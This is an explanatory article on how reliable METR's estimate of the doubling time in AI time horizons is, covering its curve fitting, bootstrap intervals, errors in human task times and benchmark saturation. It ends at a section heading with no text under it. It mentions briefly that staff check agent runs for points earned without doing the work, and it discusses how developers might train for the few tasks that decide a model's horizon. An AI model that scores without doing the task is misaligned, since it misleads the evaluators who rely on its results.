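# How statistically reliable is the doubling trend in AI time horizons?

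## How a time horizon and its doubling time are estimated

A time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR gives an AI agent (a language model plus software that lets it run commands and edit files) a set of computing tasks, most of which skilled people have also attempted while being timed. The time a task takes a skilled person is its human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time of tasks on which METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of success.

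Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent growth looks faster, with a doubling time nearer four months. METR's chart of this trend is one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, and forecasters extrapolate from it to estimate when AI will manage tasks that take a person a month. But Moore's law tracks a physical quantity, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, while every point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate.

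METR has published three versions of its task suite: TH1 in March 2025, TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. The first two use the same statistical method. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR reports on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and are much tidier than most paid work, so a horizon also does not measure the share of jobs an agent could do.

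### Tasks, human times and attempts

TH1 contained 170 tasks from three collections. Software Atomic Actions supplied 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. A short one is looking up a fact on Wikipedia, a 56-minute one is writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour one is writing custom graphics-card code to speed up a trading simulator. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. TH1.1 has 228 tasks. In both versions, a program scores the result, and each task has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

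To find a task's human time, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times their attempts, which it calls baselines. The baseliners get broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and on HCAST they earn a bonus for finishing and another for beating other people's times. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the human time is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts the models' results better. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) puts the ordinary average about 25% higher.

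RE-Bench instead gives people a fixed eight hours and uses their average score as the pass mark. Tasks without a usable baseline rely on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the TH1.1 data, report that tasks typically have about four human attempts and that 29% of tasks use expert estimates.

METR excludes failed baselines when it sets human times, because many people failed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early and start another task. Discarding these failures makes human times too short, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baselines succeed. Lack of context makes human times too long, because baseliners have never seen the project before. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, contractors took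 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, typically eight, since it can pass on one run and fail on the next. METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass threshold at human performance. Staff also review runs in which the agent may have earned points without doing the work.

### The logistic curve

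For one agent, the data now consist of a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. METR fits a curve to them with the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's human time. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other unknown, β, is the steepness, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

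The same formula can be written as odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If a task is twice as long as the horizon, the odds of success are one to two (a 33% chance) when β = 1 and one to four (a 20% chance) when β = 2. For a given β, the odds depend only on the ratio of h to t, which is why the method uses a logarithmic scale throughout.

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so setting (h/t)^β = 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β = 1 and half if β = 2. In the March 2025 data, the 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

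Two parameters determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. According to METR's limitations note, an agent's 80% horizon can fall if the agent improves only on very hard tasks, because better results on long tasks flatten the whole curve. More flexible curves avoid this problem, and METR and others have since tried several, but estimating them precisely requires more tasks.

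METR's method draws on item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests. Test designers usually estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from the answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. METR can then fit each agent separately and express its ability in minutes or hours rather than on an abstract scale. This approach assumes that human completion time is a decent guide to how hard a task is for AI.

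Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. These values maximise the weighted sum, over all tasks, of S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p), where S is the observed success rate on a task.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes eight attempts at each of six unrelated tasks.

| Human time | Passes out of 8 | Success rate | Probability on the fitted curve |
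|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 100% | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 63% | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 88% | 65% |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 | 13% | 35% |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 3 | 38% | 18% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 0% | 5% |

The best fit has h = 49 minutes and β = 1.27 (with natural logarithms). The invented results are symmetric around the geometric midpoint of the range, so h should equal that midpoint, and √(5 × 480) is about 49. The 80% horizon is 49 × (1/4)^(1/1.27), or about 16 minutes. No task in the list takes 49 or 16 minutes, because the horizons are the task lengths at which a curve fitted to all six results crosses 50% and 80%.

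The curve also misses some of the results by a wide margin. The agent did better on the task of 2 hours 40 minutes than on the one half as long, which no falling curve can reproduce. Real results are similarly uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at some length therefore depends partly on luck from run to run and partly on which tasks METR happened to include.

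### Task families and the bootstrap

Real task suites contain clusters of similar tasks. One HCAST family consists of building crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can make a three-by-three crossword has a good chance of making a five-by-five one. Sixteen such tasks carry much less information than sixteen unrelated ones. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between counting every task in full and counting every family once. METR reported in a March 2026 modelling note that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

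The families matter more for the error bars. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, the 228 tasks of TH1.1 fall into only 79 families. METR wants to know how far a horizon would move if someone had written a different set of tasks, but it cannot afford to find out directly. Instead, it estimates this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that draws new samples from the existing data. METR's version is hierarchical. It draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and attempts for each chosen task. Finally, it recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the new horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

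The six invented tasks illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose one draw leaves out the task of 1 hour 20 minutes and picks the 30-minute task twice, with everything else unchanged. If the repeated task counts double, the horizon rises from 49 minutes to about 77. The opposite swap lowers it to about 31. Both are reasonable samples from the same six tasks. With the real suites, the interval has usually extended about a factor of two in each direction.

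These intervals account for random variation in the sampling of tasks and attempts. They treat the human times as exact, although METR's modelling note estimates that one baseline in five differs from the true length of its task by more than about a factor of three. They also assume that the logistic curve is correct, and they don't account for kinds of work missing from the suite.

### From horizons to a doubling time

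METR uses release dates only in the last step. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the date the developer announced the model, then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared vertical distance between the points and the line. The fit includes models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the curves behind the individual horizons contain no dates, so the method does not guarantee an exponential trend. If progress had stalled, the points would have flattened out.

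If the agent with the 49-minute horizon came out one January and a successor with a 147-minute horizon came out the next, the horizon tripled in 12 months. Tripling is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, doublings, so the doubling time is 12 divided by 1.58, or about 7.6 months. With more than two models, the regression fits one line to all of them, and METR gets an interval for the doubling time by refitting the line to each bootstrap sample.

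A single model's horizon and the growth rate across models can be wrong independently of each other. Suppose a faster group of baseliners would have done every task in half the time. Both horizons would halve, to 24.5 and 73.5 minutes, but the second would still be three times the first, so the doubling time would still be 7.6 months. On the logarithmic chart, multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

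Much of the error in METR's horizons is shared across models, because all the models face the same tasks, and tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI. A suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

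A factor shared by all the horizons also has a limited effect on forecasts. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. METR writes in the accompanying blog post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift arrival dates by only about two years.

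Errors that affect only some models, however, change the slope of the trend line. If the 147-minute horizon alone were too low by a factor of two, the true doubling time in the example would be 4.6 months. If it were too high by the same factor, the true doubling time would be more than 20 months. Such an error has a smaller effect on a trend fitted to many models over many years than on one fitted to only the latest few.

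Errors that grow with task length also change the slope of the trend line, because later models' horizons depend on longer tasks. Suppose METR's human times are right for one-minute tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, so that the recorded time in minutes is the true time raised to the power 1.1. An eight-hour task then looks 85% longer than it is. Every horizon is raised to the same power, so the 49-minute horizon becomes 72 minutes and the 147-minute one becomes 242. The ratio between them grows from 3 to 3.35, which shortens the measured doubling time from 7.6 months to 6.9 and makes progress look about 10% faster than it was.

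A drop of 10% is small compared with an 85% error in the longest tasks, and METR uses the same reasoning in its limitations note. Human times in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so an error that builds up over the whole range can change the long-run slope only a little. Errors can distort the trend more over a short period. If the best models' horizons doubled four times in some period, and METR overstated the last horizon by a factor of two relative to the first, the data would show five doublings and a doubling time a fifth too short. The note includes a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that because most of the longer tasks have no baseline, consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

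*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside analysis, reached a similar conclusion after carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The data did not allow a test of whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

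The estimated slope has already changed once for reasons unrelated to any new model. When METR (2026) switched from TH1 to TH1.1, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell and those for several recent models rose. The trend line since 2023 became steeper, even though nearly all the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals.

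## March 2025: the seven-month doubling and its first error analysis

METR announced the trend on 19 March 2025. In the first version of the paper, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. The version that Kwa and colleagues presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, added the word "Software" to the title and featured OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Both versions put the doubling time at about seven months. The later one gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and moves the central forecast for month-long tasks from late 2029 to mid-2029.

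Both versions use the 170 tasks of TH1. METR drew on more than 800 baselines, which took people 2,529 hours in total. Hired professionals attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR staff did the very short Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) tasks in a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is longer than many of these tasks take.

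For the first version, METR tested 13 models and fitted the trend to the 11 that were at the frontier when they came out. These 11 range from OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). GPT-2 could not work with METR's agent software, so METR counted it as failing all the longer tasks. In place of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR ran two related models and plotted them at the original models' release dates.

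### What the oldest models add

The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is too long to measure models from before 2023, so METR created SWAA, a set of shorter tasks. METR staff wrote 71 tasks without trying any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

These tasks put three early models on the chart, which matter a great deal to the fit. The standard error of a regression slope is s/√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, xᵢ is the release date of model i and x̄ is the average date. A model far from the average date therefore reduces the standard error much more than one close to it. Six of the 11 models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, so the average date falls in the middle of 2023. GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for about 70% of the sum under the square root. Without them and GPT-3.5, the sum shrinks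 by a factor of about 14, and the standard error is nearly four times as large for the same scatter.

METR describes the error bars without SWAA as "super wide" in its limitations note. But when it left out SWAA and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025, the growth rate was still within 11% of the long-run rate. So the data from recent models point to a similar doubling time, but they could not have established it on their own.

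The early models also add precision only to the estimate of the average growth rate since 2019. If the rate changed during that period, a line through all 11 points would still give a narrow interval for the average, but that average would no longer describe current progress.

Human times on the shortest tasks, which come from SWAA, leave out some work that human times on longer tasks include. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On SWAA, the clock starts only after the person has read the general instructions. If METR timed SWAA tasks the way it times HCAST tasks, the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be somewhat longer, and the trend somewhat less steep.

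### The sensitivity analysis

METR tested how far noise could have moved its result by tracking the date at which the trend line reaches a horizon of one working month. For each source of noise, it randomly altered the data 10,000 times, recalculated the date each time and looked at the spread of the dates.

METR first resampled the tasks and individual runs, as in its bootstrap, and also the models, since 11 points are few for a regression. It then tried ten combinations of its own analysis settings, with and without the weights for task families and with different strengths of regularisation (a penalty that makes the success curves shallower). Finally, it multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times.

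The limited set of tasks and the variation between runs accounted for most of the uncertainty, while random errors in the human times had very little effect. With all sources of uncertainty combined, the 80% interval for the date was about two years wide, and METR put little probability on a doubling time much longer than eight months.

That last result depends on METR having drawn the error for each task independently, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out across the suite. They would not have cancelled if the recorded times for all the long tasks had been too long by the same factor. Independent errors can also bias the horizon, as METR (2026) explained a year later. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long by chance, and an agent that passes them looks more capable than it is. For the best models of early 2026,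 METR's rough correction lowered the 50% horizon by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The problem mostly affects models with horizons near the top of the task range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 50 minutes was well below that.

The settings METR varied did not include turning regularisation off. METR turned it off in March 2026, after deciding that it had been a mistake.

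The exercise left out other sources of error, such as the kinds of work missing from the suite. It also did not vary the effort put into getting good performance out of each model, although that effort was uneven. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes to the same software for the other models. The analysis also assumed that the trend would continue and would apply to real work. METR attributed most of its uncertainty about the date to those two assumptions.

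METR ran further checks on a slightly different version of its data and code. It tried keeping only the baseliners it trusted most, using the best or the worst human time for each task, removing RE-Bench, and replacing release dates with estimated training dates. It found the results "largely robust". But giving agents partial credit instead of a pass or fail raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about 50 minutes to nearly two hours. METR thinks this method also makes the trend too steep, because partial credit is more common on the longer tasks.

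### Exponential, linear or hyperbolic growth

A doubling time only makes sense if growth is roughly exponential, so METR compared how well three curves fit the data. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. In exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor every year. In hyperbolic growth, the horizon rises so fast that it becomes infinite at a finite date. The exponential curve fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two fitted badly.

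A single model is enough to show that the linear curve fails. A straight line from almost zero in February 2019 to 50 minutes in February 2025 passes through about 39 minutes in November 2023, but the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released that month had a horizon of under nine minutes.

The high R² is weaker evidence against gentler departures from an exponential. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon that the line accounts for, and that variation was large because horizons grew by a factor of a thousand or more. With these release dates and a seven-month doubling time, an R² of 0.96 still leaves a typical miss of a factor of 1.6, or nearly five months of progress. Misses of that size could obscure a moderate bend in the trend.

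METR considered more flexible curves. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate changes exponentially. It can closely match an ordinary exponential, so it could hardly fit worse than one. Another was an S-shaped curve, which looks just like an exponential early on but eventually levels off. METR decided that with only 11 models, extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve predictions. That is a sensible reason to prefer the simple curve, but it does not rule out the alternatives. A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four different shapes fitted about equally well.

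### The check on SWE-bench Verified

METR also repeated its analysis on tasks it had not written. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, and contractors had already sorted the issues into time ranges by how long an engineer would need to fix them. METR took published results for six models, set each issue's human time to the geometric midpoint of its range, and treated issues from the same project as a family. Growth was again exponential but much faster, with a doubling time of under three months according to METR's announcement.

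| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

In the thirteen months between the GPT-4 model and o1, the horizon grew 4.6-fold on METR's tasks, doubling every 5.9 months, and 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, doubling every 2.4 months.

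METR's explanation is that the contractors underestimated the easy issues. They were estimating times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and leaving those hours out matters much more for a five-minute fix than for one that takes an afternoon. To check, METR had baseliners fix four issues marked as taking under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33, compared with the 3.9 that METR's conversion had assigned. Two issues marked as one to four hours took between two and three hours, close to the assigned two. The weaker models' horizons came out far too short because they depended mainly on the easy issues, while o1's was about right.

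This error is large enough to explain the whole gap. The two groups of issues differ by a factor of 31 on the contractors' scale (3.9 minutes against 120), but by a factor of only 4 in METR's timings. Each doubling on the contractors' scale is therefore only about 0.4 of a doubling in METR's timings. Dividing 2.4 months by 0.4 gives a doubling time of about 6 months, almost the same as on METR's own tasks. The correction relies on just six issues, so some of that agreement must be luck. Even so, the 2.4-month result gives no good reason to think that the true doubling time was under three months.

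The SWE-bench Verified result does give a reason to worry about errors in human times. An eightfold error for the shortest tasks distorted the trend this badly because the benchmark's human times span a factor of only about 120. METR's own suite spans a much wider range, so a similar error would distort its trend less, but the effect would not disappear. If METR had underestimated the human times for its shortest tasks eightfold relative to its longest, with the error shrinking steadily in between, a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a true one of about nine.

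### Why METR trusted the trend

METR's confidence in the slope rests on the idea that models share much of their error, and the data support this. Across tasks, the success rates of different models have a correlation of about 0.71. When METR measured how much better or worse each model did on a task than the time it takes humans would predict, the correlation was still 0.38, so models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

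METR also scored its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources, changing environments or the lack of any way to check an answer. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set. This suggests that progress was not confined to the tidiest problems, though all the tasks came from METR's suite.

However, shared errors cancel out much better in comparisons between similar models than in comparisons across six years. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks that take a few seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's depends mostly on tasks that take minutes or hours. If the hour-long tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon would rise and GPT-2's would not change. The large growth between the two models, roughly ten doublings, protects the long-run slope from such errors.

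The release dates of the 11 models show how much protection that gives. The table shows the effect of changing some of the horizons, starting from a seven-month doubling time.

| Change to the horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30% lower | 7.1 months |
| All six models from May 2024 onwards 30% lower | 7.5 months |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 twice as long | 7.8 months |
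| GPT-2 at 0.5 seconds instead of 3 seconds | 6.0 months |

The last row tests METR's claim, in its limitations note, that it does not matter whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds because the slope would be "pretty similar". Calling a one-month difference "similar" is generous, but the difference is small for a sixfold error in the most influential point on the chart. The estimate in every row also falls within METR's confidence interval.

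Errors in the same direction add up, though. If the true horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were twice as long and those of the six latest models were 30% lower, the doubling time would be about 8.4 months, just outside the interval. METR's bootstrap cannot account for such a combination when it comes from errors in the human times. In its March 2025 announcement, METR expressed confidence in a wider range of one to four doublings a year, or a doubling time of three to 12 months. This range covers every error in the table and the SWE-bench correction.

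## 2025: few tasks where the best models stood

During 2025, the 50% horizon of the best model on TH1 rose from about one hour to nearly five, but few of TH1's 170 tasks were that long. Of the 170, 66 took a person 30 seconds or less. Only 14 took eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR had human baselines for just six of those 14. Half of the 14 were the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, so at most seven tasks took longer than eight hours.

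In March 2025 this hardly mattered, because the suite easily covered the task lengths at which the best models went from passing to failing. They passed nearly every task under four minutes and, as METR reported, fewer than 10% of those above about four hours. But models soon began to pass more of the long tasks. In the results of Kwa and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4% of its attempts at RE-Bench, and o3, which came out two months later, passed 40%. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails, and the suite was running short of tasks that the best models mostly failed.

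### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, noted that most of the year's progress at the frontier was between horizons of one and four hours. TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range, separate from its 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The author liked the measure but objected to what people inferred from it about AI timelines, the race between the US and China, and the merits of individual models.

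With so few tasks, passing one or two more can noticeably raise a model's horizon, and a developer could train for those passes deliberately. The paper that introduced HCAST describes the topic of every task. Most of those between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours are machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" contests, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A company could buy or generate training data on just those topics. The post does not accuse any company of this, but it points out that developers have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway. If they do, the chart partly measures how well models perform the skills their developers currently emphasise.

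The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes (56 in METR's later table for TH1). The model passed about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, which seems to put its horizon above an hour. But it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, most of which were capture-the-flag contests.

Fitting a logistic curve to these results gives a horizon of about an hour because the curve has only two parameters. The table shows the best fit to invented success rates with the same sudden drop. The fit gives each range of task lengths equal weight and treats every task in a range as if its length were the range's geometric midpoint.

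| Human time | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 15 minutes | 90% | 96% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 70% | 65% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 60% | 34% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 0% | 13% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 0% | 4% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 0% | 1% |

A curve steep enough to fall from 60% success to nearly zero between one task-length range and the next would also predict almost no failures on the shorter tasks, where this agent fails 10% to 30% of the time. The best-fitting curve puts the 50% horizon at 59 minutes and is off by 26 percentage points on the one-to-two-hour tasks. If the agent had passed two out of six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, the horizon would rise to 75 minutes.

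Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be between an hour and a half and two hours if it were read directly from the model's success rates instead of from a fitted logistic curve. That is at or beyond the top of METR's 95% interval of 28 to 94 minutes. The interval assumes that the logistic shape is right, so it does not cover error from a wrong shape.

The post's author suspects that Anthropic avoided training its models on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous, but offers no direct evidence. Still, the dip persisted after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, passed about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and 16 hours. Either a weakness in one subject or bad luck in the choice of six tasks could produce this pattern, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

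### Whether the curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot* also makes the stronger claim that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic formula. It recovers the trend from each model's average score on HCAST by assuming the same steepness (β = 0.7) for every model, without data on which tasks each model passed.

Several readers tested this idea and it did not hold up. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of human time. The horizons still grew exponentially, although the error bars became huge where the line fitted badly. Another reader estimated the success rate at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length and found a similar trend. The author then conceded that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter much. The METR employee attributed the exponential growth to the suite's task lengths being spread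 roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' average scores have risen roughly linearly over time.

However, the second reader's intervals were wider than METR's. Fitting a logistic curve uses tasks far from the horizon to help estimate it, which adds precision only if the curve has the right shape. When few tasks lie near the horizon, more of the apparent precision depends on assuming that it does.

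Small differences in score also produce large differences in horizon. A commenter on the post noted that o3 scored 66% on the whole suite, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Their horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about twice GPT-5's, but its score is only five points higher, which is eight or nine tasks out of 170 if every task counts equally.

### Lopsided intervals

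As models improved in 2025, METR's confidence intervals widened, mostly on the upper side. The last two columns of this table show how far each bound is from the estimate, as a ratio.

| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Estimate ÷ lower bound | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28 to 94 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
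| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 81 to 411 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The intervals widen because few tasks with uncertain outcomes are left. By late 2025, the best models passed most of the short tasks that make up the bulk of TH1. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an April 2026 post about the later TH1.1 suite, points out that the interval depends mostly on tasks of lengths where the success rate is near 50%. In the logistic model, one attempt gives information about the curve's position in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.02 at p = 98%, so about 13 attempts at 98% give as much information as one at 50%.

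An invented example shows where the lopsidedness comes from. Suppose an agent passes 90% of a large set of 30-minute tasks. The suite also has ten unrelated eight-hour tasks, of which the agent always passes four and always fails six. With only two task lengths, the logistic curve goes exactly through both success rates and crosses 50% at 5.2 hours. Now suppose we draw ten times from the long tasks with replacement, as the bootstrap does, and keep the 30-minute results fixed.

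| Passed tasks among the ten drawn | 50% horizon | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 hours | 4% |
| 2 | 2.7 hours | 12% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 22% |
| 4 | 5.2 hours | 25% |
| 5 | 8.0 hours | 20% |
| 6 | 15 hours | 11% |
| 7 | 46 hours | 4% |
| 8 | 915 hours | 1% |

The middle 95% of the draws ranges from 2.0 to 46 hours. Having three fewer passes than the original sample divides the horizon by 2.6, and having three more multiplies it by almost nine.

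When the draw contains extra failures, the curve still crosses 50% between 30 minutes and eight hours, and tasks at both ends of that range constrain it. When passes replace three of the failures, the agent succeeds on 70% of the eight-hour tasks, so the crossing point lies beyond the last task. Its position then depends on how fast the curve is falling. The curve drops only from 90% to 70% over four doublings of task length, so it needs another two and a half doublings to reach 50%. That puts the horizon at 46 hours, well past the longest task in TH1, which takes 30 hours, although this agent never attempted anything longer than eight hours. With one more pass, the curve is so flat that the estimate has no practical meaning.

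Claude Opus 4.5's upper bound of 1,268 minutes, or about 21 hours, was also in a range where TH1 had almost no tasks. METR attributed the high bound to the shortage of long tasks rather than to the model's abilities, and wrote that it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours. After METR added long tasks for TH1.1, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

METR's main defence of wide intervals is that models share much of their error. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR employee wrote that differences between models are "generally significant" because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite. This is true of the models' ranking, but much less true of the size of the gap between them near the end of a suite. If a weaker agent passes 80% of the same 30-minute tasks and two of the ten long ones, both of which the stronger agent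 also passes, its horizon is 2.0 hours and the stronger agent leads by a factor of 2.6. If an easier draw of long tasks lets the stronger agent pass seven and the weaker one four, their horizons are 46 and 4.3 hours, a gap of almost 11 times. The easier draw raises both horizons, but it raises the stronger agent's far more because that agent is closer to the end of the suite.

### Why more attempts do not help much

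METR can't make up for its few long tasks by running more attempts at each, even though running an AI agent again is much cheaper than writing a new task. When an agent has passed a task eight times out of eight, a ninth attempt adds almost no information. METR found that GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. It always passed half of the rest and always failed the other half.

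The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a suite has m unrelated tasks of about this length and an agent makes n attempts at each. The standard error of its average success rate is

√((V + W/n)/m),

where V is the variance of the success probability from task to task, and W is the average variance from attempt to attempt on the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. If GPT-5's chance was 50% on each task with mixed results, V is 1/6 and W is 1/12.

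| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 112 | 11.2 points |
| 14 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 10.9 points |
| 28 | 4 | 112 | 8.2 points |

Multiplying the attempts by 125 barely changes the precision, but spreading the original 112 attempts over twice as many tasks cuts the error by more than a quarter. Nguyen and Fithian account for this in their reanalysis by treating repeated attempts at a task as correlated. METR's bootstrap also accounts for it, so the wide intervals don't come from running the agents too few times.

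A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR attributed the drop to the influence of small numbers of tasks.

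New long tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them. According to a METR reply to the April 2026 post, the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years. Four attempts at each of a hundred 16-hour tasks could take 6,400 hours of professional time, two and a half times as much as all the baselines for TH1. Long tasks are also harder to make self-contained and to score automatically, so more money would not solve the whole problem.

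### METR's own account of the limits

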